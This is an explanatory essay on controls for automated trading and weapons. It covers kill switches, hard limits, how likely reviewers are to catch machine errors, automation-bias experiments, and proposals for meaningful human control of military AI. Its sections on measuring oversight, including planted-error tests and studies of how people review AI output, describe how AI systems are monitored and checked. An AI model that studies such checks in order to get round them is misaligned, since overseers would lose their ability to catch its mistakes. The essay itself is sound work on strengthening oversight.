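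Citigroup had been warned about its controls. In May 2018 it sent half of a paired trade to an exchange and missed the alert that the exchange had rejected the other half, a mistake that cost $2.7 million. The alerts appeared in sequence and were not ranked by size. Over the following years, the Prudential Regulation Authority repeatedly gave the firm feedback about its trading controls. The regulator also criticized the firm for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. The two regulators together fined Citigroup about £61.6 million. According to 11KBW (2024), a set of barristers' chambers, the case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

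Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup added the $4 billion block in London, reduced the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and put the price control back to 5 per cent. The basket limit is still loose. A trader who meant to sell $58 million but entered 50 times as much would create a $2.9 billion basket, which the block would not stop. The lower limit on each stock might catch some of that, but a basket of hundreds of stocks can be very large without an unusually large order in any one of them.

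ESMA's 2026 briefing covers many of the same weaknesses. It resulted from a review that followed the 2022 "flash crash" in the Nordic countries, where exchanges had executed some of Citigroup's orders. ESMA does not count a limit as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. It recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order details, and that repeated soft warnings should also alert the staff who monitor trading.

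Retyping the order might not have caught the Citigroup error, since the trader could have put 58 million in the wrong field twice. Making the trader type the total value in dollars would have been a better check, provided the system had a price to compare it with.

Under the briefing, firms should also check the running total of child orders against the parent order, so that an algorithm cannot get stuck in a loop as Power Peg did. The guidance is not binding, but national regulators can use it when they inspect firms.

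ESMA also warns that, in trading software that uses machine learning, many small adjustments could add up to a substantial change that nobody has tested. It suggests that firms consider retesting such software after retraining it. After a year of retraining, the software may be making quite different decisions under the managers' original approval.

### Kill switches and trading halts

Limits are meant to stop a bad order before it is sent, while a kill switch is for orders already in the market. Rule 15c3-5 does not mention a kill switch, but European law requires "kill functionality" at both firms and exchanges. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) contains the requirement for exchanges. The table also includes an automatic cut-off for a firm's own software and the market-wide halt for American stocks.

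| Control | Trigger | What it stops | What remains | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's kill switch (EU) | Staff at the firm | Any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders | Completed trades and the positions they created | Yearly, with twice the firm's recent peak volume |
| A firm's automatic cut-off (EU) | A preset number of repeated executions | The trading system, until a designated employee turns it back on | Completed trades and positions | Part of the same yearly test |
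| An exchange's kill switch (EU) | A request from a member that cannot delete its own orders, erroneous duplicate orders, or a suspension | The member's unexecuted orders | Completed trades and positions | Part of the exchange's yearly self-assessment |
| A market-wide halt (US) | A fall of 7, 13 or 20 per cent in the S&P 500 share index since the previous day's close | Trading in all listed shares, for 15 minutes or the rest of the day | All positions, which investors cannot sell on an exchange until it reopens | Industry-wide exercises |

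A firm's kill switch has to be selective as well as fast. Asked whether one button must cancel everything, ESMA describes the duty in *Kill functionality* (2017) as being able to cancel "any or all" outstanding orders immediately on any or all exchanges. To cancel selectively, a firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Knight's staff could not quickly trace the positions they were seeing, so they would have had trouble cancelling only the bad orders.

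Cancelling orders would have done little for Knight, because a kill switch removes only orders that have not yet traded, and Knight's child orders were trading at about 1,500 a second. SMARS would also have kept sending new ones. Knight needed to shut down the program itself. European law covers that separately, under the emergency plans it requires of firms. The kill switch suits Citigroup's case better, because most of that order had not yet traded.

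The automatic cut-off would have suited Knight best. It counts how often a strategy has repeated itself and disables the system at a set number, even if nobody yet understands the problem. Trading then stays off until a designated person turns it back on. At Knight, by contrast, the orders continued while people were unsure what to do.

All of these controls leave the firm with the positions it has already built up. Knight still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its orders stopped, and its loss depended on the prices at which it could close them. Stopping can also create risk. The Citigroup trader was selling shares to hedge a client's trade, and cancelling a correct order of that kind halfway through would leave the firm exposed to a fall in prices. European firms must therefore have a plan for their remaining positions and be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting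 the market.

The yearly test is useful, but it may not be hard enough. Firms must show that their systems and controls can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. A runaway program could send much more than that, and PMON's delays at Knight show that a monitoring tool can fail under the load it is supposed to reveal.

A market-wide halt is meant for general panic and would probably miss one firm's mistake. The American exchanges made the present thresholds permanent in 2022, after falls of 7 per cent had stopped trading for 15 minutes four times in March 2020. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts, so its errors were unlikely to move the index much. Citigroup's order was all selling, but the fall of about 4 per cent in Europe would not have reached even the lowest American threshold. Exchanges can also pause trading in a single share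 whose price moves too sharply, which suits errors like Knight's better.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Automated trading systems should usually have a hard limit and a cut-off that stays in force until somebody turns the system back on, because stopping is fairly safe. A firm that stops sending orders may lose money or miss an opportunity, and investors may be unable to sell for a while, but the shares still exist and the market can reopen. The same rule may not suit every automated weapon, since stopping one may be less safe.

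An air defence battery that stops firing during a missile attack may be destroyed within a minute. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot in 2003 carried that risk. A cut-off after a fixed number of shots would carry a similar risk, because ten missiles fired in a minute could come from a faulty system or from a working one facing ten real targets. An enemy who learned the number could also send cheap decoys to trigger the cut-off.

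The comparison with automated trading works better for weapons that search for a target than for missile defence. If a Harpy breaks off its search, an enemy radar usually survives until the next attempt. That may matter a great deal to a pilot who has to fly past the radar, but stopping by default is still easier to justify than it is in missile defence. Nuclear retaliation is different again, because a cut-off that an enemy could trigger would undermine deterrence.

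Financial mistakes are also easier to repair than deaths like those of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655. American exchanges have rules for cancelling trades at clearly erroneous prices, and a firm can pay compensation. But cancellation has limits. For example, one European provision lets an exchange revoke trades if its own systems malfunction, which would not cover a typing error at a bank. Knight lost $460 million on trades that were not cancelled, but its parent company merged with a competitor the following year and the business carried on.

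Trading firms can also detect mistakes by their size, which most weapon crews can't do. A $444 billion basket is obviously wrong for a desk that meant to sell $58 million, and a computer can flag it from its size alone. When a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, no limit on the size or number of shots would have caught the mistake, because the only error was the label the system had given the aircraft.

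## How to tell whether human review can change the outcome

A wrong label on a radar track usually gets through unless a reviewer notices it, disagrees with the machine and stops the action in time. An armed force can estimate how often that will happen by splitting the review into steps and measuring each one. (All numbers in the worked examples are illustrative. Those from experiments are real.)

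### The chance of stopping a mistake

Suppose software labels a crop-sprayer "hostile drone", and a soldier has a few seconds to stop the gun from firing. The soldier will prevent the shot only if everything in the table happens. Each probability is conditional on the events in the rows above it.

| Condition | Illustrative probability | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The soldier has enough time to check | 0.5 | Compare the time available with the time a competent person needs |
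| The evidence could reveal the error | 0.4 | Give experts only what the soldier could see, and ask them to find known errors |
| The soldier is willing to disagree with the machine | 0.5 | Run exercises in which the evidence contradicts the label |
| The order to stop takes effect | 0.9 | Run drills on the real equipment |

The chance of stopping the mistake is the product of the four:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09

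The soldier would stop about 9 per cent of wrong shots, although none of the steps looks hopeless by itself. A perfect abort button would raise that share only to 10 per cent. A camera picture that raised the chance of revealing the error from 0.4 to 0.8 would double the share to 18 per cent.

The abort button still matters because noticing a mistake does little good without a way to stop it, as at Knight Capital. If the gun needed the soldier's approval to fire, the soldier could stop it by withholding approval, and the last probability would be close to 1.

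Testers have to measure these probabilities under realistic conditions, because they tend to drop at the same time. When 40 drones arrive in one night, the soldier has less time for each and the radar picture is probably worse. Multiplying results from separate, calm exercises would overstate how well the review works.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) used a similar breakdown to study people overseeing AI systems that write software. It followed 71 attempts at tasks containing a planted defect that caused no visible failure. In one task, billing software ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. In 35 attempts, the participants' checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect, while in five others they investigated plausible but unrelated risks. Having the evidence did not guarantee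 that they would catch and fix the defect.

### How many cases a reviewer can handle

Two reviewers who receive 120 proposed targets an hour have 120 minutes between them, or one minute for each target. If a proper check takes four minutes, they can check 30 targets an hour. The other 90 must wait or go through without a proper check. If they all wait, 540 targets will be waiting after six hours.

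A commander could give reviewers enough time by adding six more of them or by accepting only 30 proposals an hour. Doing neither amounts to deciding that most targets will not get a proper check, even if nobody writes that decision down. Review time can also fall below the average when proposals arrive in bursts. If 60 arrive in ten minutes, each gets 20 seconds of review.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI builds and tests, recommends comparing the median review time with the time available and tracking the length of the queue. If a competent reviewer could not finish in time, the paper recommends taking the action out of the approval queue and letting the machine act within preset limits. This is more honest, though it may sound like giving up on human control, because officials would have to defend those limits as a standing authorization instead of pointing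 to a review that nobody has time to do.

Another way to save time is to send people only the cases in which the machine has low confidence. How well this works depends on whether the machine's confidence is lower when it is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At 120 cases an hour, that is about 47 reviews an hour compared with 36. Reviewers still never see the cases that the machine gets wrong with high confidence.

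### How likely an alarm is to be real

A reviewer also needs some idea of how often alarms are false. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in a given year is 0.1 per cent, and a warning system would detect 95 per cent of attacks. It also produces one false alarm every two years. Bayes' rule, which tells people how to update a probability when they get new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

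true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms) = 0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.5) ≈ 0.2 per cent

The system detects nearly every attack, yet about 499 of every 500 alarms are false because attacks are so rare. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the "base-rate trap". It adds that requiring a stronger match before raising an alarm may help less than expected, because the system will also miss more real targets.

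A second sensor can help a lot, but only if it fails for different reasons than the first. In the table, the second sensor also detects 95 per cent of attacks.

| Evidence | Expected true alarms a year | Expected false alarms a year | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.00095 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Two sensors, where the second repeats one false alarm in 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 64% |
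| Two sensors sharing a faulty computer, where the second repeats nine false alarms in ten | 0.0009 | 0.45 | 0.2% |

The direct sensor data that showed that NORAD's warnings were false were independent in this sense, but a second officer looking at the same display is more like the sensor in the last row.

To avoid false reports of exploding stars, the astronomy network described in *SNEWS* issues an alert only when detectors at different experiments raise alarms within ten seconds of each other. Each detector may raise up to one alarm a week, but the network's target is one false alert a century. Four detectors form six possible pairs, and chance alone would produce a matching pair of alarms about once in 97 years. This calculation assumes that the detectors' false alarms are unrelated, so a software fault shared by several detectors would make it invalid.

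Requiring two sensors to agree increases the number of missed attacks. If each detects 95 per cent of attacks and they miss attacks independently, both will detect only about 90 per cent. Astronomers can accept missing a few events, but a government might not accept missing one attack in ten.

An alarm with a 0.2 per cent chance of being real is still worth taking seriously, because it makes an attack roughly 700 times more likely than on an ordinary day, when the chance would be about one in 365,000. That justifies waking people up and starting engines, but not launching missiles. In a crisis that raised the chance of an attack in a particular month to 1 per cent, an alarm from the single sensor would have about a 19 per cent chance of being real. A rule that an officer wrote in calm times can't take account of this change if it sets the same response to every alarm.

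### Why agreement rates mislead

Suppose 100 of 1,000 detections are wrong and reviewers approve 98 per cent of the 1,000. They reject only 20, so they catch at most 20 of the errors and let at least 80 through. If they choose the 20 at random, they probably catch about two.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* states that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measurable error rate is not reviewing. This is a good rule over thousands of cases, but it is unfair to a reviewer who has seen only a few dozen. If the machine is wrong 1 per cent of the time, there is a 60 per cent chance that 50 cases will contain no errors.

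Counting how often reviewers agree with wrong AI answers can overstate their deference, because some would have been wrong without AI too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which AI gave the wrong diagnosis in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's answer matched the error in 93 of them. The pathologists had also diagnosed the same cases without AI, and in 81 of the 93 they had been wrong then too. In the other 12, they had changed from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. With the AI's help, 477 readings went from wrong to right.

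The trial could distinguish deference from ordinary error because it had a record of what people thought without the machine. Reviewers elsewhere can create a similar record by writing down their own judgement before they see the machine's output, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends. Analysts who prepare a target list over several days have time to do this, but an air defence crew with ten seconds could do it only in exercises.

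### Planted errors

A more direct test is to slip known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many the reviewer catches. The planted cases should arrive at unpredictable times and look like the real ones. Testers should also plant correct cases, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. In a live targeting system, testers must make sure a planted target can never reach a weapon, even if every reviewer approves it.

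If a reviewer catches 9 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 18 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10 to 31 per cent. This estimate is precise enough to show that the review is weak, but not to rank two reviewers with similar scores.

Planted errors are usually easier to find than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on software that turns ordinary questions into database searches. Researchers planted 60 examples each of eight kinds of error. Checks based on fixed rules stopped every planted error of the kinds they covered, and checks that relied on an AI judge stopped 70 to 90 per cent. But the checks stopped only 43.7 per cent of the wrong answers that the software itself produced. Human reviewers may differ from automatic checks, but tests of them have the same limitation,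 because testers can plant only the kinds of mistake they have thought of.

People may also look harder when errors are common. If one case in ten has a planted error, reviewers will soon expect them, and their score will be a poor guide to how they perform in a quiet month when one case in a thousand is wrong. Planting one error in every 200 cases would be more realistic, but then 50 planted errors would require 10,000 reviews, or about 83 hours of work for the two reviewers with 120 cases an hour. Testers can make the cases more realistic by reusing mistakes from past operations. Even an imperfect test gives reviewers a reason to keep checking if they expect an occasional planted error.

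### Experiments on automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported it to the aviation industry as a warning about cockpit design. The details are in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*.

Eighty students completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressing a button when something needed a response. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always correct.

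The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them even though the gauges or map showed that they were wrong. Students believed the aid was less reliable than it was, estimating on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent.

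The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events against 84 for the others. The aid prevented more mistakes than it caused, but a safety test that reported only the total would not have shown that it caused mistakes people would hardly ever have made by themselves.

Skitka's team then tried several remedies with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Teaching students about the two kinds of mistake reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them notice events the aid had missed.

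The participants were students playing a simple game, so the exact rates do not transfer to missile crews. The failure of the second crew member is still a warning for organizations that plan to make review safer by adding another signature.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military identification task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether participants were told that its source was well tested.

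People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent for those with a bit more and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as distrust among beginners, followed by overconfidence and then better judgement. Changing an answer is not always a mistake, which weakens the evidence for this interpretation. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

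Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Among trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

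This is encouraging. The cadets also sensibly changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the source was well tested. The study can't establish that military training was the reason, because cadets differ from civilians in other ways and took the test three years later. It also couldn't measure how often people fail to act because a machine gives no alert.

The study also reports high distrust, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. Whatever protected the cadets from bad advice apparently did not make them more willing to accept good advice. But the reported distrust is probably too high. The paper counts people as rejecting advice if they kept their first answer, and its 516 cadet trials are about equal to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets got AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds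 in which the advice already agreed with the cadet.

Reviewers who distrust automated detections can be as dangerous as reviewers who defer to them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore goes beyond catching errors and sets the standard that the person and the machine together should do better than either alone. Meeting that standard requires counting the correct detections that reviewers reject as well as the errors they miss.

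Most of the recent evidence comes from studies of doctors. The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan, who diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and their diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other half's after adjustment. Some of that gap may come from losing three pieces of good advice rather than from following bad advice. The trial could not separate these effects because it had no group working without AI.

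*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals because the AI system was simulated.

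Pathologists resisted bad advice much better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of the cells in a sample. Wrong AI advice turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The rate was the same with and without time pressure, but the mistakes were larger when time was short.

Results vary this much partly because participants have different reasons to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when paid online participants judged unfamiliar cases. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that the size of the effect appears to depend on the task, the display and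 who is accountable. An armed force therefore has to measure the catch rate of its own crews on their own equipment rather than borrow one from a hospital or a flight simulator.

### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule for a mission if they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

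ARI's five-second minimum comes mainly from research on how quickly drivers of automated cars can understand the traffic around them. According to ARI, people need about three seconds for even a minimal understanding and continue to improve until about seven. ARI calls its minimum deliberately conservative and accepts that time alone is not enough. It also wants training, better displays, and certification of AI systems before the Pentagon buys them, including a list of known failures and unsuitable uses.

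Inspectors could check a fixed minimum from a weapon's logs, and commanders would have to justify removing the human instead of doing so by default. But the evidence from driving is a weak basis for the number, because a driver who looks up sees the road, while a soldier may have only a label to look at. In the opening example, raising the chance of having enough time from 50 to 80 per cent would raise the chance of stopping a mistake only from 9 to 14 per cent.

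ARI also relies on the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that they had about a minute. Either way, they had more than five seconds, and Patriot would probably qualify for the urgent-defence exemption.

The proposal leaves two other gaps. ARI intends human approval to be the normal arrangement, but a minimum delay does not guarantee this, because a gun that counts down from five and fires unless somebody objects would also give a human five seconds. The law should state that the weapon does not fire if nobody answers. It should also apply the delay to each target separately, because a soldier who gets five seconds to consider 40 drones has an eighth of a second for each.

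### Extending meaningful human control

The five-second rule would not apply to software that only recommends targets, since a person already approves each strike. Even the 20-second approvals that Israeli officers alleged in Gaza would pass it easily. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) address this gap by proposing to extend "meaningful human control" to decision-support systems. Campaigners introduced the phrase in the debate over autonomous weapons to distinguish real control from a formality.

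Under their standard, the people making decisions must be able to:

1. Assess whether what the AI reports is true.
2. Form a considered and well-informed judgement about its recommendation.
3. Evaluate the likely effects of acting on it.
4. Filter the AI's information and advice.

They propose three ways to achieve this. Designers should build displays around human limits and slow the process at the most serious decisions. Commanders should define who is responsible for what. Training should teach users to question the system as well as operate it.

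Their most useful distinction is between review time limited by the threat and review time limited by an order. People under attack cannot change how long a missile already in flight will take to arrive. But a commander who judges reviewers by how many targets they approve has created the time shortage and can end it by asking for fewer. In the capacity example, that would mean accepting 30 proposals an hour instead of 120.

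They also doubt that AI would give leaders more time after a nuclear warning. If software saves three minutes by processing sensor data faster, but officers need four minutes to verify its conclusion, the leader loses a minute. This concern is sound but doesn't always apply, because some outputs are quick to verify. For example, if the software reports that a satellite detected a launch, an officer can check the satellite's data, provided the system allows it.

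The proposal also addresses operators' willingness to disagree with the machine, which a minimum delay does not. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrides the machine will probably take the blame, while one who follows it can blame the AI. Training is unlikely to overcome that incentive unless commanders also protect people who raise reasonable objections. The experimental evidence for training is also mixed. It reduced one kind of error among Skitka's students but not the other, and the doctors in Pakistan did worse when given flawed advice despite 20 hours of training.

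Part of the argument depends on disputed facts. Amoroso and colleagues use the allegations about Gaza to argue that Israel violated the laws of war. Israel denies the account of its reviews, and Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds per target are probably incorrect. The proposed standard would make sense even if those reports were wrong, because it describes what any reviewer needs.

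Its main weakness is that it sets no pass mark. A government could declare that its officers are "in a position to assess" the AI's reports without showing that they ever catch a mistake. Planting errors in the reports could test whether they do. For example, a military manual could require reviewers to catch a stated share of the planted errors at the pace of real operations, without rejecting too many correct targets. It could also require commanders to reduce the number of proposals when reviewers fall short.

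Amoroso and colleagues would prefer to put their standard in a treaty, but they recognize that relations between the major powers make one unlikely soon, so their second choice is national doctrine and military manuals. An armed force could adopt the standard this way without waiting for its rivals, and could show the test results to its own inspectors while keeping them secret from an enemy. But it could drop the standard just as easily when a war began and commanders wanted more targets.
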